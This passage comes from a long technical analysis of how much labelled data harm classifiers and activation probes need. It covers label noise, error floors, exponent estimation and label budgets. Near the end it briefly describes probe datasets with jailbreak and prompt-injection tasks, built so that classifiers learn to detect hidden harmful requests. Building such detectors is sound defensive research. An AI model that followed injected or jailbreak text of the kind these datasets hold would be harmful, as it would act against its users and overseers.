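Each row has roughly a tenth of the misalignment 1−η of the row above. With clean labels this divides the error by about three, but with noisy labels it divides the excess by eight to ten. The excess is now proportional to 1−η itself instead of its square root. Expanding the formula for small misalignment gives

excess ≈ (√ρ/σ)(1−η)/(2π).

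The picture of two lines crossing in a round cloud of points shows why. With clean labels, every text in the wedges between the true border and the learned one is a mistake. With noisy labels, those texts are close to the border, where labels are nearly random and even the true rule is often wrong, so putting one on the wrong side adds little expected error. When the angle between the lines halves, half as many texts are in the wedges and each adds about half as much error, so the excess error falls to about a quarter.

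For ridge, the noise leaves the exponent of the misalignment unchanged, so the exponent of the excess is twice the noiseless one:

excess ~ n^(−2αm/(1+2αm)), with m = min(r, 1).

With α = 1.5 and r = 0.2, the exponent rises from 0.19 to 0.375. Halving the excess then takes about 6 times as many labels, compared with 40 times as many for halving the noiseless error.

Noise still raises the total error in every row of the table, and the classifier learns f* a little more slowly. At σ²/ρ = 0.1, the ridge equations imply that the classifier needs about 28% more labels to reach the same estimation noise. The increase is modest because fitting a linear score to binary targets already acts like a large amount of noise. A penalty that is too weak still produces the plateau described earlier.

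### The crossover

When the noise and the misalignment are both small, the excess is approximately

(√(σ²/ρ + 1−η) − √(σ²/ρ))/π.

Early in training, the misalignment is much larger than σ²/ρ, so the noise hardly matters and the excess error falls at the noiseless rate. Later, σ²/ρ is the larger term and the excess error falls at the faster rate. The change comes at about the point where the noiseless error would equal the floor. With a floor of 3.2%, that is a total error of about 4.5%, so a team whose filter is wrong 15% of the time on such data should plan with the slow noiseless exponent. The team's plotted curve will be misleading later, because total error flattens near the floor just as the excess error starts to fall faster.

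Cui, Loureiro and colleagues had already described a crossover of this kind for regression in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*. There the effect is reversed, and noise slows the decline in error, because squared error does not penalize mistakes less when they fall near a decision boundary.

The evidence is weaker for support vector machines. Cui and colleagues simulated noisy data, chose the best penalty at each n, and saw the decay of the excess error change from the noiseless max-margin rate to one with exponent α/(1+α). They do not derive this limiting exponent or state the range of r for which it holds. The result also applies to a tuned penalty, not to the vanishing penalty that defines the max-margin classifier.

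A rough counting argument suggests that the limit cannot hold for small r. If labels near the border are unreliable, each label carries limited information, and n labels are too few to detect a feature that contributes less than about 1/n of the variance of f*. Those features start at about K = n^(1/(1+2αr)) and together carry about K^(−2αr) of the variance, so the excess can fall no faster than n^(−2αr/(1+2αr)). The exponent 2αr/(1+2αr) equals α/(1+α) at r = 1/2 and is smaller when r is below 1/2. With α = 1.5 and r = 0.2, for example, it is 0.375, while α/(1+α) is 0.6. If this argument is right, ridge achieves the best possible exponent for r up to 1, and the advantage that max-margin classifiers have in the noiseless theory disappears once reviewers disagree.

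Cui and colleagues also found the noisy exponents in real images without added noise. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, they estimated α ≈ 1.28 and r ≈ 0.28 for a polynomial kernel. The support vector machine's error fell with an exponent near 0.56, whereas the noiseless formula gives 0.26. On handwritten digits with r ≈ 0.5, the curve began at the noiseless rate and later steepened to the noisy one. The Fashion-MNIST result conflicts with the count above, unless the steep slope is temporary. The choice of test data could also explain the slope. In their main image experiments, Cui and colleagues tested each classifier on the whole dataset, including the training images. If they did the same here, that alone would make the error fall too steeply at large n.

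### Tsybakov's margin condition

Two sets of labels can have the same error floor but very different learning curves. In *Asymptotic Universality for Learning Curves of Support Vector Machines*, Opper and Urbanczik trained max-margin classifiers on a quadratic rule with two types of noise. One was Gaussian, and the other added or subtracted a fixed amount, about 0.2 standard deviations of the true score, with equal probability. They matched the two floors at about 8%. The error above the floor fell as 1/n with Gaussian noise and exponentially with the two-valued noise, although the learned rule approached the true one at the same speed in both cases.

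The difference comes from the texts near the border. With two-valued noise, the label of every text within 0.2 of the border is a coin toss, so either classification has the same expected error. Every text further away has a noise-free label. Once the learned border lies almost entirely inside the coin-toss band, hardly any mistakes remain that raise the expected error above the floor.

Opper and Urbanczik's classifiers fitted every noisy training label exactly, and their error still approached the floor. The rule in their setting has a fixed, finite complexity, and the kernel has many further features that can fit the noise without harming predictions on new data. Fitting the noise does more harm when the features follow a power law, at least in ridge regression, so a team with noisy labels should tune the regularization penalty.

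Alexandre Tsybakov's margin condition limits the share of texts that are ambiguous. Let p(x) be the probability that a reviewer labels text x harmful. Then |2p(x) − 1| is 0 when the reviewer is equally likely to choose either label and 1 when the label is certain. The condition requires the share of texts with |2p(x) − 1| ≤ t to be at most C·t^κ, for some constant C and margin exponent κ. A larger κ means fewer ambiguous texts.

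In the Gaussian noise model, that share is about t·σ/√ρ for small t, so κ = 1. With σ²/ρ = 0.1, reviewers would split more evenly than 60 to 40 on roughly 6% of texts. If the true scores are spread evenly near the border, the excess grows as the angle between the two rules raised to the power 1 + 1/κ. For κ = 1, it grows as the square of the angle. As κ grows, the relationship approaches the noiseless case, where error is proportional to the angle. Steinwart and Scovel's limit on nearly random labels is the same type of condition. Cui and colleagues leave open how existing rates under such conditions relate to the capacity and source exponents.

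### Disagreement, random flips and bias

Some label errors have nothing to do with borderline content. A reviewer clicks the wrong button, or a software fault attaches a label to the wrong text. Suppose each label flips with probability p, whatever the text. The floor is then p, and the excess is (1−2p) times the noiseless error. Misclassifying a text near the border now adds as much to the excess as misclassifying any other text, because labels near the border are as reliable as the rest, so the ridge exponent does not double. A flip rate of 10% and boundary noise with σ²/ρ = 0.1 give nearly the same floor. With α = 1.5 and r = 0.2, however, halving the excess takes 40 times as many labels under random flips and about 6 times as many under boundary noise. With 10% of labels flipped, ridge also needs about 2.5 times as many labels to reach a given level of estimation noise.

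Systematic bias is worse than either. Suppose all reviewers read the policy too strictly and flag every text whose true score is above −0.25 standard deviations, when the intended threshold is zero. Their labels are perfectly consistent, but the classifier learns the wrong border and misclassifies 9.9% of texts under the intended policy. More labels from the same reviewers only help it learn that wrong border more precisely.

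| Label error | Measured error with unlimited labels | Error under the intended policy |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary noise, σ²/ρ = 0.1 | 9.7% | 0% |
| Random flips, p = 0.1 | 10% | 0% |
| Threshold too strict by 0.25 standard deviations | 0% | 9.9% |

The measured error in the table assumes that the same reviewers also labelled the test set. Under boundary noise and random flips, the floor consists entirely of faults in the test labels, and the classifier ends up following the policy. Under bias, the test shows no errors. A team can detect bias only by comparing its labels with those of someone with independent authority over the policy, such as the people who wrote it.

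### Estimating the noise from disagreement

If two reviewers label the same texts independently, their disagreement rate d indicates the floor. In the Gaussian noise model their noisy scores have a correlation of ρ/(ρ+σ²), so d = arccos(ρ/(ρ+σ²))/π, and

floor = arccos(√cos(πd))/π,

which is about d/√2 when d is small. A disagreement rate of 10% implies a floor of 7.1%. If random flips caused the same disagreement, the floor would be only 5.3%. To find out which is the better description, a team can plot disagreement against the score of a reasonably good classifier. Boundary noise produces a peak near the threshold and random flips produce a flat line. A bias that both reviewers share does not show up at all.

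Published relabelling exercises are often hard to interpret in this way. Liu and colleagues, who built the reasoning guard GuardReasoner, sampled its apparent errors on 13 benchmarks and had three annotators relabel them. The annotators had master's degrees in technical subjects and could see the guard's predictions and explanations. They agreed 93.8% of the time, and a majority vote settled the rest. With the corrected labels, the average F1 of the 8-billion-parameter guard rose from 84.09 to 90.98. Taken at face value, this increase implies that wrong benchmark labels caused more than 40% of the guard's shortfall from a perfect score.

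That is probably too generous. The annotators looked only at texts where the guard and the original label disagreed, so a correction could only help the guard. Texts where both were wrong still counted as successes. The annotators had also just read an argument for the guard's answer. The 93.8% is not a reliable value for 1 − d either, because it comes from a selected set of disputed texts and from people who had all seen the same explanation.

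The results for a competing guard, Meta's LLaMA Guard 3, strengthen this suspicion. On harmful prompts its F1 rose by less than one point, from 68.47 to 69.37, while GuardReasoner's rose by almost nine, from 81.09 to 89.92. Correcting randomly flipped labels would help a weaker classifier somewhat less than a stronger one, but hardly ten times less. On the OpenAI Moderation benchmark, LLaMA Guard 3 led by 79.69 to 72.00 before the corrections and trailed by 77.66 to 83.36 after them. Some of the original labels were surely wrong, but to find out how many, annotators would have to relabel a random sample without seeing any model's answer.

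Some disagreement may not be noise. Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues (2026), in *Who Decides What Is Harmful?*, argue that people's cultures and moral views shape what they find hateful, so no single label is correct for everyone. Their system keeps a profile of each user, with separate tolerance thresholds for ten dimensions such as insult, violence and dehumanisation. It updates the profile whenever the user flags a sentence or lets one pass. The system predicted individual judgements up to 32% more accurately than filters that ignore the user.

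If differences between people are stable, a classifier that is told whose judgement it has to predict can have a lower floor. If half of the noise variance at σ²/ρ = 0.1 came from such differences, identifying the person would lower the floor from 9.7% to about 6.8%. This requires more labels, because each person needs a profile, and Gajewska and colleagues' system does not give a profile full weight until it has 100 ratings. The 32% is also a best case. And a company that enforces one policy for everybody needs to decide which reading of the policy is right and have its reviewers apply it, rather than learn a separate border for each reviewer.

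### What noisy test labels do to a measured curve

Test labels contain the same mistakes as training labels unless a team takes special care with them. If a classifier's true error is E and test labels flip independently with probability p, the measured error is

E + p − 2Ep.

With p = 10%, a classifier that improves from a 3% true error to 1.5% appears to improve only from 12.4% to 11.2%. Label noise can also have a large effect on an estimated exponent, for example if 5% of the test labels are flipped for the earlier classifier with 20% error at a thousand labels and a rate exponent of 0.4.

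| Labels n | True error | Measured error | Apparent exponent since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20.0% | 23.0% | – |
| 10,000 | 8.0% | 12.2% | 0.28 |
| 100,000 | 3.2% | 7.9% | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.3% | 6.1% | 0.11 |

Someone who fitted a straight line to the measured errors would conclude that the task was hard and more labels nearly useless, even though the classifier was improving at a steady rate. Fitting a floor along with the slope avoids this mistake, provided that the measurements get close enough to the floor to estimate it.

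The formula assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the test labels. When they coincide, the measured error is too low. This can happen if the same reviewers, or related language models, label both the training and test sets. For example, larger Qwen models voted on the training labels for Qwen's guard models.

Extra labels are often more useful in the test set, which is small enough for several reviewers to label every text. How much they help depends on the type of noise. If errors are random flips, a majority vote of three reduces the share of wrong test labels from 10% to 2.8%. Under boundary noise with σ²/ρ = 0.1, it reduces the share only from 9.7% to about 6.6%, because reviewers are effectively guessing on borderline texts, and the majority of three guesses is no more accurate than one.

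## Estimating the exponents and computing a label budget

To use the rate formulas, a team needs values of α and r for its own texts, kernel and policy. Cui and colleagues estimate both from a sample of labelled examples. The exponents give only the slope of a learning curve, so the team must also train a classifier on a pilot set of labels and measure its error.

### The estimation procedure

Cui and colleagues treat a sample of m labelled examples as if it were the whole population. For texts, their procedure would run as follows.

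1. Compute the kernel matrix G, an m × m table whose entry for texts i and j is K(x_i, x_j).
2. Find the eigenvalues g_k and unit eigenvectors v_k of G, from the largest eigenvalue down. The variance of eigenfeature k is ω_k = g_k/m, and its value on text i is √g_k times the i-th entry of v_k.
3. Train a max-margin classifier that gets all m labels right, and read off its weight θ_k on each eigenfeature.
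4. For each k, add up everything from feature k onwards: V(k) = ω_k + … + ω_m and S(k) = θ_k²ω_k + … + θ_m²ω_m.
5. Plot both sums on log-log axes, pick the stretch of each curve that looks straight, and fit a line to it by least squares.

If the power laws hold, V(k) falls as k^(1−α) and S(k) as k^(−2αr). Log-log slopes of −0.5 and −0.6, for example, would mean α = 1.5 and r = 0.6/(2 × 1.5) = 0.2. The sums are smoother than the individual variances and weights, so it is easier to fit a line to them. They drop sharply as k approaches m, because the sample has no more features to add, so the fit has to stop well below m. Cui and colleagues choose the fitting range by eye.

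Estimating the capacity exponent α requires no labels, since the first two steps use only the texts. A company with a large log of chatbot prompts could estimate α before paying reviewers to label any of them.

Estimating the source exponent does require labels, and the procedure is partly circular. Nobody knows the true rule, so the third step uses a trained classifier instead. According to the theory, a max-margin classifier trained on m labels has learned only about m^(1/(1+αr)) features. With α = 1.5 and r = 0.2, that is about 200 features for a thousand labels and 1,200 for ten thousand. Its weights on later features depend more on how the training algorithm fills gaps than on the policy. The team can therefore estimate r from a small sample only for the coarse part of the rule. It has to assume that the same power law continues into the fine part, which the classifier would learn from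 extra labels.

Wrong labels can also make the estimate of r too low. If reviewers flip 10% of labels at random, 36% of the label variance becomes noise spread evenly over all m features, and a classifier that has to match every label must use low-variance features to fit this noise. A probe with a few thousand weights may be unable to match every label if there are more texts than weights. Cui and colleagues found that logistic regression or a regularised hinge loss gave much the same r on their images, so a team could use one of those instead.

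### Tests on images

Cui and colleagues tried the procedure on three image collections, each cut down to two classes. They used a Gaussian (RBF) kernel on all three, and also a polynomial kernel of degree 5 on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The last column of the table follows from their values of α and r.

| Images | Kernel | α | r | Max-margin a | Ridge a | Labels to halve the error (max-margin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
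| CIFAR-10: 10,000 photographs, animals or transport | Polynomial | 1.51 | 0.07 | 0.095 | 0.086 | × 1,400 |
| The same photographs | Gaussian | 1.005 | 0.07 | 0.067 | 0.063 | × 38,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST: 14,000 t-shirts or coats | Gaussian | 1.72 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.22 | × 12 |
| MNIST: 14,702 handwritten 8s or 1s | Gaussian | 1.65 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.28 | × 6 |

To check the predictions, they trained both classifiers on random subsets of each collection, averaged the errors over 50 draws, and plotted the results next to lines with the predicted slopes. They describe the agreement as very good overall.

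The test was easier than the one a safety team faces. Cui and colleagues estimated the exponents from every label in the collection, then predicted errors for smaller training sets drawn from it. A team with a thousand labels has to estimate the exponents from those labels and predict errors for larger training sets.

The measured max-margin curves are also too steep, because the test set included the training images, which the classifier already gets right. Their share of the test set grows with n. At n = 1,000 they make up a tenth of the 10,000 images and add about 0.11 to the apparent rate exponent, more than the whole exponent predicted for the photographs with a Gaussian kernel. At n = 100 the distortion is only about 0.01. The experiment is good evidence that the exponents put the collections in the right order of difficulty, and fair evidence about the size of the exponents for the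 clothes and digits. For the photographs, only the measurements at small n are of much use.

Spigler and colleagues had earlier made a similar comparison with unseen test images. The part of the rule beyond the n-th eigenvector controls the error, so they used the kernel matrix to estimate how quickly the labels' coefficients on the eigenvectors shrink. This gave predicted exponents of 0.36 for the digits and 0.07 for the photographs, against measured exponents of 0.4 and 0.1. They call the agreement good, and it is good as a test of the theory. For a label budget, though, a gap of about 0.03 or 0.04 matters much more when the exponent is small. Halving the error on the digits takes 6.9 times the labels at the predicted exponent and 5.7 times at the measured one. On the photographs, it takes about 20,000 times the labels at the predicted exponent and 1,000 times at the measured one.

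### Two answers for the same photographs

For CIFAR-10 with the Gaussian kernel, Cui and colleagues give two different pairs of exponents. They report α = 1.005 and r = 0.07 in the main text, but α = 1.16 and r = 0.10 in the appendix that explains the procedure, for what they describe as the same 10,000 photographs. The results table in the journal version has the lower pair.

Halving the error takes about 38,000 times as many labels with the lower pair (exponent 0.066) and about 790 times as many with the higher pair (exponent 0.104), though the two predictions might not look very different on a plot of learning curves. Rounding r also matters, because a value that rounds to 0.07 could be anywhere from 0.065 to 0.075, and over that range the multiple falls from 81,000 to 20,000.

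The size of the sample might explain the discrepancy. If the true exponents are 1.005 and 0.07 and the list of features stops at number 10,000, the sums V(k) and S(k) lack their infinite tails and fall faster than they should. Around k = 15, their slopes would give α ≈ 1.16 and r ≈ 0.10, which are the appendix's values. This could be a coincidence, since Cui and colleagues don't say why the pairs differ. But sums that stop early always have this bias, and it is worst when α is close to 1. With true values of 1.5 and 0.2, the same cut-off would give 1.56 and 0.21 at k = 100, an acceptable error.

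A second discrepancy in the same work has little effect on the label budget. For handwritten digits with a Gaussian kernel, another appendix gives α = 1.5 and r = 0.5, while the main text gives 1.65 and 0.39. Halving the error takes 5.0 times as many labels with the first pair and 5.9 times as many with the second.

If the product αr is 0.3, a 10% error in it changes the halving multiple by roughly a quarter. If the product is 0.07, the same error changes the multiple by a factor of 2.5 to 3. The estimates are therefore least reliable for hard tasks, where a team most wants to know whether more labels are worth buying.

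### Estimating smoothness from the labels

Lai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimality of Kernel Classifiers in Sobolev Space*, propose a simpler estimator that doesn't require a trained classifier. They compute the eigenvectors v_j of the kernel matrix and project the list of labels y directly onto each one, p_j = v_j·y. If the size of p_j falls as j^(−u), the smoothness of the labels is

s = (2u − 1)/α.

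In the notation used here, s = 2r.

Noise adds roughly the same amount to every projection. This hardly changes the large early projections but is much larger than the small late ones, so a line fitted to all of them is too flat. Lai and colleagues therefore fit only the early projections and call the method Truncation Estimation. They tested it on a regression problem where s was known to be 0.5, using 2,000 points and a little noise. Fitting every projection gave a poor estimate, while fitting the first 100 gave 0.53.

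They then applied it to images with three neural tangent kernels, again keeping the first 100 projections. They drew 5,000 images at random, estimated s, and repeated this 50 times. The average estimates hardly depended on the kernel. They were about 0.49 for handwritten 1s and 7s, 0.44 for trousers and sneakers, and 0.20 for cars and horses, which correspond to r of about 0.24, 0.22 and 0.10. Cui and colleagues used other kernels and other pairs of classes, so one set of values can't be used to check the other.

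The two methods also measure the smoothness of different functions. Cui and colleagues use a score that passes gradually through zero at the border between the classes, whereas Lai and colleagues use 2p(x) − 1, where p(x) is the probability of the label +1. If reviewers never disagree, 2p(x) − 1 jumps from −1 to +1 at the border, and a jump is harder to build from smooth features. The two values of r could therefore differ even on the same data and kernel.

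Despite this, the rates look the same. Lai and colleagues prove that the excess error of a kernel classifier, trained by gradient descent and stopped at the right time, falls at least as fast as n^(−sα/(2(sα+1))). Substituting s = 2r gives the noiseless ridge rate. Their guarantee allows for noisy labels, and for one family of kernels they prove that no method can guarantee a better exponent.

Repeating the estimate on random subsamples is worthwhile because it shows how uncertain the budget is. For cars and horses, the standard deviation was about 0.07 for s and 0.035 for r. If α is 1.5 and r is 0.10, a ridge classifier needs about 400 times as many labels to halve its error. If r is one standard deviation lower, it needs 4,900 times as many, and if r is one standard deviation higher, about 120 times as many.

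Lai and colleagues also point out that if some of the rule's coefficients shrink quickly and others slowly, the slow ones determine the true smoothness, but the estimator returns a value in between. Harm policies may well have this structure. For example, a policy that bans all instructions for making weapons and all veiled threats combines a rule about topic with a rule about tone and context. An estimate dominated by the weapons cases would make the budget too small, and the team would discover this only after the easy gains had ended.

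### From a slope to a number of labels

Nobody appears to have published estimates of α and r for text labelled harmful or harmless. Wu and Wei fit learning curves directly to such data without estimating the two exponents. The budgets below are therefore illustrations. They use α = 1.5 and r around 0.2, which are within the range of the image collections, but real harm labels could be easier or harder to learn.

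Suppose that a pilot classifier trained on n₀ labels has error E₀. Under a pure power law, error = C n^(−a), the pilot fixes the constant as C = E₀n₀^a. Solving for the number of labels that brings the error down to a target E gives the label budget:

n = n₀ (E₀/E)^(1/a).

For a max-margin classifier with α = 1.5 and r = 0.2, 1/a is 1 + 1/0.3, or about 4.33. If its error is 12% at 1,000 labels, reaching 6% takes about 20,000 labels (1,000 × 2^4.33), and reaching 3% takes about 400,000. The table repeats the calculation for slightly different values of r. The waiting time assumes 300 new labels a week.

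| r | a | Labels for 6% error | Wait | Labels for 3% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.18 | 44,000 | 2.7 years | 1.9 million |
| 0.20 | 0.23 | 20,000 | 1.2 years | 406,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 13,000 | 9 months | 161,000 |

The range of r in this table is about as wide as one standard deviation either side of the mean in the experiments of Lai and colleagues, who used 5,000 labels for each estimate. A team with 1,000 labels is unlikely to estimate r more precisely. It could reasonably conclude that it can reach 6% if it speeds up its labelling, and that 3% is not a sensible target for this classifier. The estimate is too uncertain to justify a contract for exactly 20,000 labels.

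The pilot error is also uncertain, and the formula raises it to the power 1/a. If the team measures 12% on a thousand test texts, the standard error is about one percentage point. A true pilot error of 11% would reduce the budget for reaching 6% from 20,000 labels to about 14,000, and a true error of 13% would increase it to about 28,500. With ten thousand test texts, an error of one standard error would change the budget by only around 12%, but the test texts would need half as many labels as the 20,000 budgeted for training.

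### Adding an error floor

With an error floor F, the same calculation applies to the excess error:

n = n₀ ((E₀ − F)/(E − F))^(1/a).

Suppose the team uses a ridge classifier, and disagreement among its reviewers on borderline texts puts a 4% floor under the measured error. The pilot's 12% error is then 8 points above the floor. A target of 6% is 2 points above it, so the excess has to fall by a factor of four. At the noisy ridge rate, again with α = 1.5 and r = 0.2, the exponent is 0.375, so the team needs 4^(1/0.375) ≈ 40 times as many labels, or about 40,000 in total. More labels cannot bring the measured error down to 3%, because that is below the floor.

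The figure of 40,000 is too optimistic, because an error of 12% is still well above the crossover to the noisy rate. Solving the theory's full error formula for the misalignment between the learned and true scores gives

1 − η = 1 − cos²(πE)/cos²(πF).

The misalignment is 0.122 at 12% error and 0.0197 at 6%, so halving the error requires reducing the misalignment by a factor of 6.2. Misalignment shrinks as n^(−0.375) throughout, where n is the number of labels, so this reduction takes about 130 times as many labels, or about 130,000 in total. Reaching 5% error would take more than a million.

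The budget depends heavily on the floor, which is difficult to measure. With the same pilot and the same 6% target, this calculation gives about 66,000 labels for a 3% floor and 520,000 for a 5% floor. The kind of noise matters even more. If random flips caused the 4% floor, reaching 6% would take about 1.6 million labels. It costs very little by comparison to have several reviewers relabel a random thousand texts and measure their disagreement before ordering labels.

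### Fitting the curve directly

A team can also predict the error without estimating the exponents α and r. It trains classifiers on several subsets of the pilot data, measures their errors, fits a curve of the form F + C n^(−a), and extends it to larger n. This works for any classifier, with or without a fixed kernel.

Psychologists fitted learning curves to human data as early as 1919, when one of them compared 40 shapes of curve on data from people learning to type. In *Seer*, Kadie (1995) built software that did the same for classification programs. It repeatedly split a set of labelled cases into training and test cases, ran the learning program, and fitted a curve to the resulting accuracies. In one example, the curve predicted that 218 cases would give 78.8% accuracy, very close to what the program reached with that many cases. The curve also put the highest possible accuracy at 86.2%.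 Kadie preferred curves to theory because the theory of the time mostly gave worst-case bounds and was of little use on noisy data.

A recent medical study comes closer to safety probes. Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Samples to Label for an Application Given a Foundation Model?*, trained linear classifiers on the outputs of image models whose weights they left unchanged. The task was to detect 21 conditions in chest X-rays, and they compared three models built for X-rays with one general-purpose image model. For each condition they trained on between 5 and 50 positive cases, with five negative cases for every positive one, and ran each size ten times. They then fitted

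AUROC = A − B n^(−γ),

where n counts the positive cases, and calculated how many would bring the AUROC to 0.90.

They conclude that 50 labelled cases are enough to forecast the final performance. Their AUROC forecasts did improve quickly as they raised the number of positive cases used for fitting to between 50 and 100. Forecasting the number of labels needed is much harder, because near a plateau a tiny change in AUROC corresponds to a huge change in n. Their estimates ranged from 8 positive cases to more than a million, and a few were infinite. For atelectasis, a common lung finding, the curve for the model XraySigLIP implied that 67 positive cases would be enough for an AUROC of 0.90. Training on all the available cases gave 0.81, so the forecast was wrong unless fewer than 67 positive cases were available.

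The differences between image models were often larger than any uncertainty in the fit. For spine deformities, the forecast was 77 positive cases with XraySigLIP and more than a million with XrayCLIP, another model built for X-rays. If the choice of language model matters even a tenth as much, a safety team should try its probe on activations from several models before buying labels.

The main weakness of direct fitting is that a short curve cannot separate the floor from the exponent. In the table below, one curve has no floor and an exponent of 0.23, the max-margin value from the earlier example. The other has a floor of 4% and an exponent of 0.31.

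| Labels n | Error, no floor | Error, 4% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 250 | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| 500 | 14.1% | 13.9% |
| 1,000 | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 20,000 | 6.0% | 7.1% |

Up to a thousand labels, the curves are never more than 0.15 percentage points apart, so the team would need well over 100,000 test texts to tell which one its classifier follows. But the curve without a floor reaches 6% at 20,000 labels and 3% at about 400,000, while the curve with a floor needs 82,000 labels to reach 6% and never reaches 3%.

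Estimates of α and r can help here because they come from the features, not from the shape of the curve. A measured rate of disagreement between reviewers can also help, because it gives an independent value for the floor. Fixing the exponent or the floor in this way leaves fewer parameters to estimate from the pilot. If the exponent from the kernel matrix differs greatly from the one from the fitted curve, at least one of the assumptions is wrong, and the team should not rely on either exponent for a large order of labels.

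Buying labels in stages is safer. In the max-margin example, the predicted errors at 2,000 labels for the three values of r are 10.6%, 10.2% and 9.9%, which are too close to separate with a test set of ordinary size. At 8,000 labels, the predictions are 8.2%, 7.4% and 6.8%. A test set of ten thousand texts has a standard error of about 0.3 points, which is small enough to distinguish the highest from the lowest. By then the team has bought 7,000 labels, fewer than it needs to reach 6% in any of the three cases, and it can refit the curve with the new measurements before deciding how many more to buy.

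## Measured learning curves of probes on frozen activations

Probes are the safety classifiers that come closest to the assumptions of kernel theory and have the most thoroughly measured learning curves. Wu and Wei trained thousands of probes with between 32 and a million labels each, then fitted formulas to the errors. A comparison with the theory has to start from the shapes of the curves, because there are no estimates of the capacity and source exponents.

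### Why public datasets would not do

To show a whole learning curve, a dataset must be hard enough that a probe trained on few labels does badly, and large enough that the probe's performance levels off before the labels run out. Wu and Wei probed 26 public safety datasets and found most of them too easy or too small. For 14 of them they also trained a bag-of-words classifier, whose only input is which words and two-word phrases a text contains. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. With only 32 labels, a probe on a model with 7 billion parameters reached an AUROC of 0.90 on half of the 14. The largest of the 14 training sets had about 32,000 labels.

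In kernel terms, these datasets probably have a large source exponent r. A team that ran its pilot on such data would see a steep learning curve and order too few labels for requests whose harmfulness can't be judged from topic alone.

### Six tasks built from minimal pairs

Wu and Wei built their own datasets from minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. In the harmful text of one pair, a user asks which printer makes passable twenty-pound notes at home. In the harmless text, the user asks about stage money.

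| Task | What differs within a pair | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | One name in a factual statement | Whether the statement is false |
| Sycophancy | The claim a user makes and the assistant accepts | Whether the claim is false |
| Policy violation | The policy clause shown next to some content | Whether the content breaks that clause |
| General harm | A few words of a request, seven at the median | Whether the request is harmful |
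| Jailbreak | The same, inside text written to make a model comply | Whether the request is harmful |
| Prompt injection | The same, inside data that an agent reads, such as an e-mail | Whether the request is harmful |

The facts come from Wikidata. The model Claude rewrote requests from 31 public collections, along with their harmless counterparts. A program tracked words that appeared mostly on one side of the pairs so that later pairs could use them on the other. Each task has a test set of 36,000 examples that the probes never trained on.

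The pairs are probably harder to classify than ordinary traffic. Both texts in a pair have the same topic and nearly the same wording, so the label cannot depend much on the directions in which texts vary most. This lowers r, whereas public datasets raise it. The r of a real chatbot's prompts may well lie between that of the pairs and that of the public datasets.

### Two probes on twenty models

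The study covers 20 base models (language models not yet trained to follow instructions) from five families. Qwen2.5 has the widest range, with seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

The last-token probe is a logistic regression on the activation vector of the prompt's final token at a single layer. The all-layer probe scores every token from its activations at all layers, smooths the scores along the text, and uses the highest one. On the 7B model the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has 100,352.

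On the truth task, the last-token probe does better than the all-layer probe when labels are few, by as much as 0.28 AUROC on the 72B model with 32 labels. The all-layer probe becomes better at 10,000 labels on the three largest Qwen2.5 models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. This resembles the trade-off between missed features and estimation noise in choosing a ridge penalty.

### The size law and the label law

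With a million labels, probe error (1 − AUROC) falls as a power of the model's size. Wu and Wei treat this as the floor,

F = A N^(−s),

where N is the number of parameters in billions and s is the size exponent. For the all-layer probe on the truth task, Qwen2.5 gives A = 0.147 and s = 0.216, so doubling the model's size lowers the floor by 14%. The error with n labels is then

probe error = F + (0.5 − F) · B^g / (B^g + (n√N)^g).

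The last fraction is the share of the gap between chance error and the floor that the probe has not yet closed. With no labels, the probe is guessing, so its error is 0.5 and the fraction is 1. The fraction falls to one half at n = B/√N and shrinks as n^(−g) when n is much larger than that. It depends on the number of labels n and the model size N only through n√N, so a model four times as large needs half as many labels to close the same share of the gap.

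For Qwen2.5 on the truth task, the all-layer probe has B = 3,427 and g = 1, and the last-token probe has B = 304 and g = 0.61. Far along the curve, halving the remaining distance to the floor therefore requires multiplying the number of labels by 2 for the all-layer probe and by about 3.1 (2^(1/0.61)) for the last-token probe.

The table gives the constants for the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5 and the measured number of labels that the 7B model needed. A dash means the 7B model did not reach the target with a million labels.

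| Task | A | s | B (with g = 1) | Best-fitting g | Labels for 0.15 | Labels for 0.10 | Labels for 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.054 | 0.41 | 112 | 0.42 | 330 | 920 | 19,000 |
| Prompt injection | 0.093 | 0.19 | 111 | 0.37 | 1,600 | 8,200 | – |
| Sycophancy | 0.115 | 0.41 | 1,326 | 1.33 | 1,400 | 3,000 | – |
| Policy violation | 0.129 | 0.16 | 2,388 | 0.73 | 11,000 | 220,000 | – |
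| Truth | 0.147 | 0.22 | 3,427 | 0.91 | 16,000 | – | – |
| Jailbreak | 0.172 | 0.21 | 2,135 | 0.94 | 61,000 | – | – |

Wu and Wei use g = 1 for the all-layer probe on every task, because a free g improves most of the fits very little. But the best-fitting values cut the typical miss from 0.040 to 0.012 for general harm and from 0.045 to 0.015 for prompt injection. With those values, halving the remaining distance takes about 5 times as many labels for general harm and 6.5 times as many for prompt injection. A team planning a harm filter should use these figures instead of the factor of 2 that g = 1 gives.

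On the 7B model, putting the same kinds of request inside jailbreak text also raised the number of labels needed to reach a probe error of 0.15, from 330 to 61,000.

The constants also vary by family. On the truth task, B ranges from 404 for Qwen3.5 to 3,427 for Qwen2.5, and doubling a model's size multiplies the floor by 0.76 to 0.93. The formula is typically off by 0.030 for Qwen2.5 (0.115 at worst) and by 0.015 to 0.021 for the other four families. The square root of N is also a compromise. When Wu and Wei fitted that exponent to the data, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.64 for the all-layer probe and from 0.50 to 1.48 for the last-token probe.

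### Reaching a probe error of 0.13

Solving the label law for n gives the label budget for a target probe error E:

n = (B/√N) · ((0.5 − E)/(E − F))^(1/g).

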